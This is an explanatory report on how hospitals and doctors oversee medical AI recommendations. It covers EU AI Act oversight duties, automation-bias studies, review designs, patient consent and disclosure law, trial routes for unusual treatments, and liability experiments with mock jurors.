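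*Article 14* of the EU AI Act currently requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

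These duties do not yet apply to medical AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. High-risk systems outside regulated products, such as those used in hiring, must comply from December 2, 2027. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Developers can keep selling a model that was on the market before its deadline if they don't materially change its design. Hospitals may therefore still be using exempt systems well after 2028.

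### When doctors follow wrong advice

Doctors can know about automation bias and still be vulnerable to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. As NEJM Clinician reports, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group but not the other.

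The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had taken the course and use of the tool was voluntary. The trial can't show whether the course reduced the problem, because all the participants had taken it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while looking at ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

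| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Still, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong.

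*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Recommendations that depart from majority practice are often hard to check because few colleagues have experience with them.

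### A test at a simulated bedside

Intensive care doctors did better in a more realistic simulation. Each of the 38 doctors saw six imaginary patients with sepsis, and could read their charts and examine a mannequin. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug for the next hour, saw what they thought was an AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, in which the doses were far too high or too low.

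The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a second opinion, which would probably have caught the error. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often than senior doctors (65% versus 25%).

The experimenters also tested whether doctors would stand by a refusal. For one of the unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds, but both were junior, and both went from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

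Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked. When the AI's advice was unsafe, the doctors spent more time looking at its screen, but not more time looking at its explanation. They also did not look significantly more at the charts and monitors. They seem to have noticed that the dose was strange without investigating why.

In this simulation, a doctor could have stopped all the unsafe advice by rejecting every unusual dose, because the researchers had designed that advice to look inappropriate to most clinicians. The simulation therefore shows that doctors can notice a departure from majority practice, but not that they can tell a good departure from a bad one.

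### Rejecting correct advice

The doctors in the simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 8 of those 10, but also 26 of the 90 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation is not always a mistake, since the doctor's own choice may be just as good. But if the AI is usually better than the doctor, stopping about three safe recommendations for every unsafe one loses much of the AI's benefit.

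A 2024 trial suggests that doctors often fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases, some with a language model and some with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Some physicians may have rejected correct answers, and others may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

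A hospital that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch will encourage them to reject too much. It should also measure how much good advice they reject, since clinicians who overrule an AI can be wrong more often than right, as they were in the study of middle ear diseases.

### How doctors adapt advice and respond to their peers

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed six intensive care teams and then had 25 doctors in specialist training think aloud about four real sepsis cases. Each doctor saw an AI display for three of the cases. Some displays recommended a treatment, while others showed predicted risks or what doctors had done for similar patients in one hospital's records. Only five or six doctors saw each display for a given case, so the study is better at showing how doctors reason than how common each kind of reasoning is.

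Doctors often adapted the AI's plan instead of accepting or rejecting it. When the AI recommended a second blood pressure drug for one patient, many agreed she might need it eventually but wanted to wait, or to see whether fluids worked first. This can be a sensible compromise, but evidence about the AI's original recommendation may not apply to the doctor's version, so the reviewer has to check that version too.

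Just mentioning an option could affect a decision. Of 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid from the body) for one patient, 12 considered them and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

Learning what peers had done could have the opposite effect. One doctor wanted to stop a patient's fluids and give diuretics, noticed that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. In another case, many doctors were choosing between fluids and a blood pressure drug. All those who were shown that most clinicians had not given the drug chose fluids.

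Information about peers helps a reviewer notice that a recommendation departs from majority practice. But a reviewer who rejects recommendations because they are rare will reject good departures along with bad ones. The peers in this study were also all clinicians at a single hospital, so they may not represent the profession.

Surprising advice sometimes led doctors to think of new reasons for it. One display indicated that a patient would do best with neither fluids nor blood pressure drugs. The doctor was puzzled, then guessed that a sedative might be causing the patient's low blood pressure. He or she decided to give some fluid but stop if the patient improved.

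The guess may have been right, but the display may have favored no treatment only because untreated patients are often healthier to begin with, as in the dispute over the AI Clinician. When a doctor thinks of a new explanation for odd advice, someone should check that explanation against the patient's data before the doctor acts on it.

### What happened when nine physicians revised their plans

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing an AI recommendation changes a plan a doctor has already written. For each of 200 invented cases, one of nine primary care physicians wrote a plan without AI, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the plan. An AI grader compared both versions with *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians.

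The share of plans that followed the reference work rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Ratings improved in 51 cases and fell in six. Most of the improvement came from adding steps the physicians had left out, such as tests and referrals. The physicians also rejected some bad advice, including one who declined to prescribe a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

The physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of primary care cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases. The advice helped most in the specialist cases, where the share of plans that followed the reference work doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. But primary care physicians are also least able to recognize a bad recommendation in those cases.

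No control group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Bergamaschi and colleagues also warn that their grading may reward long checklists. They cite a randomized trial in primary care in which an AI tool improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures over 14 days.

The study also can't show whether physicians are good at reviewing recommendations that depart from majority practice. The grader compared plans with established guidance, so it would probably have marked down a physician who accepted a good recommendation that departed from that guidance.

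### Comparing review designs

The doctor can record a plan before seeing the AI's recommendation. This prevents the AI from shaping the doctor's first impression, and the record shows what the AI changed, which could also matter to a jury. Some doctors prefer to work this way. One in the sepsis study said, "I still want to look through first myself".

The nine primary care physicians changed 168 of their 200 plans, which is evidence against the main worry, that doctors will defend whatever they wrote down. The benefit of deciding first is also uncertain. In a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first were right 85% of the time and those who gave their own first were right 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources (75%). Average accuracy can hide a trade-off, since deciding first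 might help doctors resist bad advice but make them slower to accept good advice.

**A second doctor who isn't told the AI's view** can examine the case and say what they would do. This avoids automation bias in the second doctor. But if 90% of specialists would choose the usual treatment, the second doctor has a 90% chance of choosing it too, whether or not departing from it is a good idea. Their disagreement with the AI is therefore weak evidence against its advice.

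The reviewer can then learn more by asking the second reader which of the other options they would accept and why, as in the check for peer agreement.

**A specialist panel for novel advice.** One reviewer may not know enough to judge something that nobody has done before. For a drug combination like the one proposed for Joseph Coates, a panel might need a blood cancer specialist, a pharmacist and someone who understands the danger of infection. Members should write down their views before they meet, so that the most senior person doesn't decide for everyone. A panel may take days to assemble, and its members may be just as suspicious of new ideas as other doctors. Requiring them to give reasons makes it easier to tell a real objection from unfamiliarity.

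**Escalation by stakes.** A hospital can save the slower checks for recommendations that could do serious or permanent harm, or that depart a long way from majority practice. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 AI recommendations a month, of which 40 depart from majority practice and four of those are novel. The time per case below is also invented:

| Review | Cases | Time per case | Staff hours a month |
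|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides first, every case | 1,000 | 5 extra minutes | 83 |
| Second reader, every case | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 250 |
| Second reader, departures only | 40 | 15 minutes | 10 |
| Panel of three, novel advice only | 4 | 1 hour for each member | 12 |

Using a second reader only for departures takes ten hours, far less than using one for every case. The hospital might decide that a low-risk departure, such as an extra blood test, doesn't need a second reader.

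Selective review works only if someone recognizes which cases need it. A treating doctor who likes an unusual treatment may not see it as unusual, which is also a weakness of the "rule of disagreement". The hospital should therefore write down in advance what triggers a second reader or a panel. It could also send 20 randomly chosen ordinary cases a month to a second reader, which would take five more hours and might reveal departures that nobody noticed.

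### Giving considerations instead of a recommendation

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctors often shouldn't be asked to accept or reject an AI's recommendation, because this reduces them to a "sense-check" on the machine and leaves little room for what the patient wants. The paper suggests that the AI could instead predict the effects of different treatments, or highlight the most relevant data, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient.

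In their example, a conventional system recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. Their alternative would predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment. The patient might decide that a small reduction in risk isn't worth daily injections. For the patient with the lung clot, such a system could estimate the chances of another clot and of a serious bleed with and without anticoagulants.

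This would make disagreements about values easier to see, because the doctor could agree with the AI's estimates and still make a different choice. It would also remove the default answer that a tired doctor might simply accept.

But the predictions may be wrong, especially for unusual treatments. The displays in the sepsis study made no recommendation about a plan if fewer than 10 of 100 similar patients had received it. One doctor complained that a display never provided an answer. No similar patients would have received a novel treatment, so the system would have to leave it out or predict its effects without that data.

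The options listed can also influence a doctor, as the mention of diuretics did. Another doctor in the sepsis study wanted the AI to predict what they would do and delete the irrelevant options. That would make the display easier to read, but it might remove the only good alternative to majority practice. A better design would keep an unusual option on the list, mark it as unusual and show how much evidence supports it.

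Lawton and colleagues' proposal would also lose some of the AI's advantage if the AI were better than doctors at choosing treatments as well as predicting results. A possible compromise is to show doctors the predictions first and the recommendation only after they have made a provisional choice.

### When minutes matter

A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing can't wait for a panel, so most of the review has to happen before the emergency. The hospital can turn the specialists' answers into a protocol with a few exclusions. At the bedside, the doctor checks those exclusions and the two or three measurements that matter most, and looks for any information the AI couldn't have had.

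The junior doctor may still be able to phone a senior colleague. The call will be more useful if the junior doctor describes the patient and asks for an opinion before mentioning the AI's advice. Asking "Her pressure is 60 despite norepinephrine. What would you do?" takes no longer than asking "The AI recommends vasopressin. Is that all right?"

Sometimes a doctor can begin with a small, reversible step. In the sepsis study, doctors who were unsure whether a patient needed more fluid often proposed giving a small amount and watching the response. One clinician said, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". This works only if the response is quick and the first dose is unlikely to do lasting harm.

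If nobody has reviewed the AI's advice beforehand and it can't be tried safely, the doctor should usually follow majority practice. The exception is when the usual treatment is clearly failing and the patient has little left to lose. In either case, another doctor should review the decision within hours, while the patient's treatment can still be changed.

### Signs that review has become a formality

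The most obvious warning sign is that reviewers accept nearly every recommendation, but how worrying this is depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose reviewers reject only five of 1,000 recommendations. If an audit finds that 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, at least 45 errors got through. If it finds only five errors, the reviewers may have caught them all.

The hospital should calculate a separate acceptance rate for recommendations that depart from majority practice. Reviewers might reasonably accept 99% of routine advice, but in the earlier example as few as 44% of departures were right. If reviewers accepted nearly all departures, they would be missing many mistakes. Rejecting nearly all would also be a bad sign, because it might mean they were turning down anything unfamiliar.

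Review times can show that a reviewer didn't have time to check a recommendation. At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word record takes five minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves the recommendation after 20 seconds can't have read it all. A long review time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

Other signs are written reasons that repeat the AI's wording and second readers who never disagree with the first doctor. A hospital can also check whether reviewers open the patient's scans and the sources the AI cites.

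The most direct check is to give reviewers test cases with known answers, mixed in with other practice cases and never used to treat real patients. The set should include good departures from majority practice as well as bad ones, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual. It also has to be large enough, because a reviewer who catches all of ten planted errors could still plausibly be missing up to 26% of errors in general. It would take about 60 catches in a row to lower that figure to 5%.

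## Consent, trials and safeguards when acting on a departure

The patient can turn down a recommendation even after it passes review. If the patient accepts, the doctor has to give the treatment in a way that will reveal a mistake early.

### What to tell the patient

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was worried about giving birth vaginally. Her baby's shoulders had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe and lasting injuries.

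In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. No fixed percentage makes a risk material, because materiality also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are. Doctors do not meet the duty by collecting a signature or overwhelming the patient with technical detail.

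By this test, the fact that most doctors would do something else is probably material too. A 75-year-old with a small lung clot would want to know that nearly every doctor would prescribe blood thinners, and why this one suggests monitoring. If the treatment is novel, the doctor often can't put a number on the risk and should say so. For example, the known side effects of each drug in a new combination don't show how often the combination will cause harm.

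A doctor can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without this conversation, and can withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. But the court warned doctors not to withhold information to prevent a choice they disagree with. A doctor therefore can't leave out the usual treatment to get the patient to agree to the one the AI recommends.

### Which alternatives count as reasonable

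Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after going home. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drugs.

In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the claimants and held that the *Bolam* test determines which alternatives are reasonable. Suppose a condition has ten possible treatments, and a doctor considers only four of them suitable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view, the doctor must explain those four, and the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. The doctor does not have to explain the other six, even if the doctor knows that other responsible doctors favor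 one of them.

A doctor usually doesn't have to mention an AI's unusual suggestion if they reject it. If they follow it, they will nearly always have to explain the usual treatment as well, since few doctors would call that treatment unsuitable.

The family's lawyers objected that a doctor's view of what is suitable includes value judgments that the patient may not share. The court was more worried that doctors would have to describe treatments they thought wrong for the patient, and would list everything to protect themselves. AI makes both concerns more serious. A system can produce 30 options in seconds, which is too many for anyone to weigh, but a doctor who shortens the list may remove the one the patient would have chosen. If a doctor rejects a suggestion mainly because of a value judgment, such as how bad a bleed would be, it is better to mention the suggestion even though the law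 may not require it.

### Whether to mention the AI

Most American adults want to know when doctors use AI in their care. In a survey of 3,488 adults reported in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026), 72% said it was extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about using AI in their care, and 81% said a provider should tell them if AI is used to make a diagnosis.

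Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, connect such findings to consent law. American doctors must disclose what is material to a reasonable patient's decision, and in one survey 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to disclose. One argument for the duty is that AI systems can be biased or fail on unfamiliar kinds of patients. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix such a system or stop using it, instead of asking patients to accept the risk. Another argument is that patients can't refuse AI if they don't know about it. Hatherley thinks a right to refuse would be far too broad and could force hospitals to run a second set of services without AI.

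Hatherley also rejects the materiality argument, saying that patients' preferences don't settle what a doctor owes them. Many patients in a homophobic society might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to disclose their sexuality. Doctors also don't list the lectures, journals and past patients that shaped their advice. Some people argue that AI threatens patients' autonomy because it has values built in and its recommendations may be impossible to explain. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that disclosing where a recommendation came from won't help a doctor explain it.

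Hatherley also warns that a hospital could use disclosure to avoid blame, claiming it did its duty by telling patients about a system it should never have used.

These replies work well for routine advice that the doctor would have given anyway, but they are weaker for a departure, where the AI may be the only reason the treatment came up. According to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, the law professor Glenn Cohen thinks the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds for believing the AI is right. Cohen makes this exception even though he is the source of the comparison with lectures and journals that Hatherley uses in the case against disclosure.

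The AI's role matters more when the doctor is relying on the system's record of being right, because that record is then part of the evidence and the patient needs to know about it. If the doctor has checked the medical argument and can defend it without the AI, the system's role is like that of a colleague who made a suggestion. Doctors should mention the AI in both cases, since doing so takes only one sentence. A doctor who has checked the argument could say, "A computer system suggested this, I have checked its reasons, and most doctors would still choose the other treatment."

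In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello proposes deciding whether to ask for patients' consent, just tell them or do neither based on how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient could do anything useful with the information. A risky departure from a usual treatment that is still available would justify at least telling the patient.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that American consent law does not necessarily require clinicians to disclose their use of AI in most cases, with exceptions such as when the patient asks or when the AI's role is material to a treatment decision. Texas is stricter. Under a bill that the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, practitioners must disclose their use of AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's records. This duty began on September 1 of that year, according to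 Pierce in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*. A separate provision in the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* requires notice by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

A Texas patient could get this notice without learning that the advice was unusual. Guidance from Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, comes closer to what such a patient needs. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* advises doctors to discuss other options, uncertainties and limitations as well as the technology.

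### Why consent is not enough

Under *Montgomery*, doctors use professional skill to work out which treatments are suitable, and the patient is entitled to choose among them. The patient's consent therefore doesn't establish that a treatment is suitable.

If the doctor had offered monitoring to the 75-year-old before anyone scanned the left leg, the patient could have fully understood the plan and agreed to it, but it would still have depended on the missing scan. Patients rarely have the means to find this kind of mistake, and those with the fewest options may be the least inclined to look for one.

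A doctor who gives a treatment is responsible for offering it, even when the patient agrees to it. Adults are free to take risks with their own lives, and a competent adult can refuse treatment altogether, but a patient's agreement doesn't strengthen a bad argument for giving a treatment.

The patient's wishes still affect the threshold for acting, but they can't supply missing evidence about how likely a clot or a bleed is.

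### Choosing a route

A doctor who decides to act on a departing recommendation has four main routes:

| Route | When it fits | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care with monitoring | Responsible peers accept the treatment for patients like this | Whether this patient is getting worse |
| Innovative treatment of one patient | The usual options are inadequate and the patient can't join a trial | What happened to this patient, but not what would have happened otherwise |
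| Trial within a single patient | The condition is long-lasting and stable, and the treatment starts and stops working quickly | Which treatment works better for this patient |
| Randomized trial | Many patients have the same condition, and it is uncertain which treatment is better | Which treatment works better on average |

The doctor should first look for a suitable open trial and offer it if there is one. If there is none and peers support the treatment, ordinary care is enough. This would apply to monitoring a carefully selected patient with a lung clot.

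In a **trial within a single patient**, the patient takes each treatment in turn, in random order and preferably without knowing which is which. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual drug for chronic nerve pain. The patient takes that drug for two weeks and the usual drug for two weeks, completes five such pairs, and records the pain each day. The doctor should ignore the first few days of each period, while the previous drug wears off. If the drugs were equally good, the unusual one would do better in all five pairs only 1 time in 32 ((½)⁵, or about 3%). This design would be useless in septic shock, because the patient might recover or die before the first switch.

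Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, suggest a similar grading for whole AI systems. They class uses as standard, innovative or experimental according to risk, and ask for closer supervision and stronger evidence as the risk rises. They give a harm more weight when its size or likelihood is uncertain. A hospital should grade individual recommendations as well, since the same system might suggest a blood test for one patient and an untested drug combination for another.

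### Unproven treatment for a patient with no alternative

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international statement of ethics for medical research, sets conditions for giving an individual patient an unproven treatment when approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient can't enroll in a trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks, burdens and benefits, and obtain informed consent. Afterwards the treatment should become the subject of research. Doctors must also record and, where appropriate, share their data, and must not use this route to avoid the protections for research participants.

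Joseph Coates seems to fit the opening conditions well, because he was too sick for the main treatment and his disease is too rare to have been studied in many trials. A patient in septic shock usually would not qualify, because standard treatment exists and often works.

The England and Wales High Court's *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), also known as *Simms v Simms*, shows what a court may look for. The case concerned two teenagers with variant CJD. Surgeons would have to place a device in their brains to deliver the drug. In infected mice, a medium dose given late in the disease had extended life by about 40%. Higher doses had caused seizures in dogs, five of which died.

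The judge, Butler-Sloss, first asked whether responsible doctors supported the treatment and then whether it was in the patients' best interests, so the parents' strong wish for it did not settle the medical question. One neurosurgeon was willing to operate, and a neurologist cautiously agreed. They planned a cautious dose, with monitoring for bleeding, and estimated the risk of hemorrhage at no more than about 5%. The teenage patients could not consent, but Butler-Sloss thought they should not lose a chance they would probably have taken.

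Her reasoning depended on there being no alternative and no significant risk of added suffering. A 5% risk of hemorrhage would be much harder to defend if an effective treatment existed. Family Law describes a later case in which the court used the same approach for a man with another form of CJD who wanted a drug that had been tested only in animals.

A ruling that a treatment is lawful doesn't guarantee that anyone will provide it. The hospital's own committee refused to allow the treatment on the day of the judgment. Jonathan Simms eventually had it in Belfast and lived until 2011, while patients with his disease survived for an average of 14 months after their first symptoms. His survival doesn't prove that the drug worked, because the other teenager had already lived for three years with symptoms before receiving any of it.

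Maurice Saatchi, a member of the House of Lords whose wife had died of cancer, proposed the Medical Innovation Bill to protect doctors in England who consulted qualified colleagues before departing from accepted treatment. Critics said that *Bolam* already protected responsible innovation and that the bill might protect reckless doctors too. The Lords passed it in January 2015, but it never became law. A second bill became the Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016 only after Parliament had removed a similar protection from it. The Act allows for a database of innovative treatments and leaves the law of negligence unchanged.

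### Testing a departure inside routine care

A hospital that expects the same unusual recommendation many times can learn more by testing it in a trial than by treating patients one by one. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot that builds a randomized comparison into routine care. The plan is to enroll about 300 patients in one intensive care unit who are already receiving norepinephrine. Software in the electronic patient record randomly assigns them to early or standard vasopressin, with the timing based on their norepinephrine dose.

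The main aim is to find out whether the software can produce two groups that actually start vasopressin at different doses. Doctors may ignore the prompts, and if 30% of each group got the other group's timing, a true difference of 5 percentage points in death rates would shrink to 2.

The pilot is too small to settle whether early vasopressin saves lives. With 150 patients in each group and a death rate of about 40%, the margin of error on the difference in death rates would be about 11 percentage points either way. Like the Intermountain trial, it tests early use, not the rule learned in OVISS.

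To test the rule itself, a hospital could have doctors record their plan each hour and randomize patients only when the rule disagrees. If the doctor and the rule would treat 80% of patients the same way, including those patients would dilute any benefit to a fifth of its size, so the trial would need about 25 times as many participants. A trial of the disagreements alone would have to screen five patients to find each participant, but would still involve a fifth as many patients overall.

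Many patients in septic shock are too ill to consent to research. The Declaration of Helsinki allows a trial to enroll them without consent if nobody with legal authority to decide for them is available, the research can't wait, and an ethics committee has approved the reasons in advance. The researchers must then seek consent as soon as possible to keep the patient in the trial.

### Safeguards to fix in advance

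Before treatment starts, the doctor should decide how to begin, what would count as failure, when to stop and what to do instead.

**A smaller or reversible first step** might be a low dose or a short course, but a low dose can make a good treatment look useless. In the mouse research in *Simms*, early treatment extended the incubation period from 52 days to 80 at the lowest dose and to 142 at the highest. The doctor should therefore write down in advance what effect to expect from a low dose.

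**A measurable sign of failure** needs a number and a plan for checking it. "Stop if the patient gets worse" leaves too much room for argument. But a sensitive test will often give false alarms. Suppose a daily blood test crosses the danger threshold by chance on 5% of days in a patient who is doing well. If each day's error is independent, there is a 51% chance of at least one false alarm over two weeks. Requiring two bad results in a row lowers that to about 3% but delays the response by a day. That delay is far too long for a sign that could mean a bleed in the brain, so the doctor should accept the false alarms.

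**A stopping date** applies even if nothing has gone wrong. Without one, a treatment that isn't working can continue because everyone hopes the next week will be better.

**A fallback** has to remain available. An unusual drug that damages the kidneys might rule out the standard drug later or leave the patient too weak for a transplant. The doctor should also check whether the treatment would disqualify the patient from a future trial.

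A hospital that treats several patients in the same unusual way needs a stopping rule for the group too. Suppose it expects serious bleeding in 10% of patients and decides to pause if four of the first 15 bleed. If the true rate is 10%, it has about a 6% chance of pausing unnecessarily. If the true rate is 30%, it still has about a 30% chance of not pausing, so someone should also review each serious bleed as it happens.

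### The decision record

Mello advises hospitals to document an AI tool's inputs, outputs and version, along with the reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendation. For a departure, the record should also include who disagreed, what the patient agreed to and when the treatment will stop. The doctor should complete this record before treatment and add later events as new entries, so that the original reasons stay unchanged.

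This invented record is for the 75-year-old with the lung clot:

| Entry | What the doctor wrote |
|---|---|
| **Date** | November 3, 2026, 2:20 p.m., before the decision took effect |
| **System version** | Hospital language model 3.1. Full prompts and outputs saved in the patient's file. |
| **Inputs** | Age 75. One subsegmental clot, confirmed by a second radiologist. Chronic kidney disease. Bleeding from the gut last year. No known cancer. I did not enter my own opinion. |
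| **Output** | Monitor without anticoagulants. The first run wrongly treated a scan of the right leg as covering both legs. We scanned the left leg, which was clear, and a new run gave the same advice. |
| **Usual practice** | Full-dose anticoagulants |
| **Reasons for acting** | In 100 patients like this one, we estimate that anticoagulants would prevent two clots and cause four serious bleeds. The patient thinks a clot and a bleed would be about equally bad. The bleeding estimate is the weakest part of the argument. |
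| **Dissent** | I asked five specialists without mentioning the AI. Four would give anticoagulants, though two of them would accept monitoring. One of the other two fears that the patient will miss a scan and nobody will notice a new clot. The clinic will phone on the day if that happens. |
| **Consent** | I explained monitoring, a short course and full treatment, with the risks of each. I said that most doctors would give anticoagulants and that an AI had suggested monitoring. The patient chose monitoring and correctly repeated the warning signs to me. |
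| **First step** | No anticoagulants for now. Phone calls every two days and an ultrasound of both legs on November 10. |
| **Stopping rule** | Stop monitoring alone and start anticoagulants the same day if a scan shows a new clot. For worse breathlessness, chest pain or fainting, the patient calls an ambulance. Review the whole plan if we find cancer, and in any case by February 1, 2027. |
| **Fallback** | The pharmacist has agreed on a drug and a dose that allow for the kidney disease. The on-call doctor has the plan. |

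## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the 75-year-old has a second clot while doctors are monitoring the first, and sues. The record shows why the doctor chose monitoring, but someone still has to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the AI's developer should pay. Courts have decided very few cases like this, so most of the evidence comes from legal analysis and from experiments with hypothetical lawsuits.

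### The outcomes mapped in 2019

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how American malpractice law would treat eight situations, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it.

| AI's advice | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
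| Standard care, and right | No harm | Harm, and the doctor is liable |
| Standard care, but wrong | Harm, but no liability | No harm |
| Nonstandard care, and right | No harm | Harm, but no liability |
| Nonstandard care, but wrong | Harm, and the doctor is liable | No harm |

The doctor is liable in two of the eight situations, and in both the doctor gave nonstandard care that harmed the patient. The AI's recommendation makes no difference. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore give standard care every time. As MedTech Dive noted in its summary, this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, even if its advice is better than theirs.

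If a nonstandard recommendation has a 69% chance of being right, as the AI's answer did against one clinician in the earlier calculation, a doctor who follows it risks liability in the 31% of cases where it is wrong. Always rejecting such advice would harm the patient in the other 69%, but the doctor would not be liable.

The table treats standard care as a single thing, which makes minority treatments look riskier than they are. Where the law protects treatments supported by a respectable minority of doctors, monitoring a carefully chosen patient with a small clot may count as standard care. This rule gives less protection to a novel treatment, like the drug combination for Joseph Coates.

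According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues predicted that the law would change to let doctors defend nonstandard care by pointing to the AI's advice, well before courts punished anyone for rejecting such advice. The 2024 restatement's move away from custom is a small step in that direction.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service (NHS), has received its first claims in which AI is identified as a possible factor. The General Medical Council has also received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

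### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

The 2019 analysis examined legal doctrine, but American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might react. They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analyzed answers from 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks.

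Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

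Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians' views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
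|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

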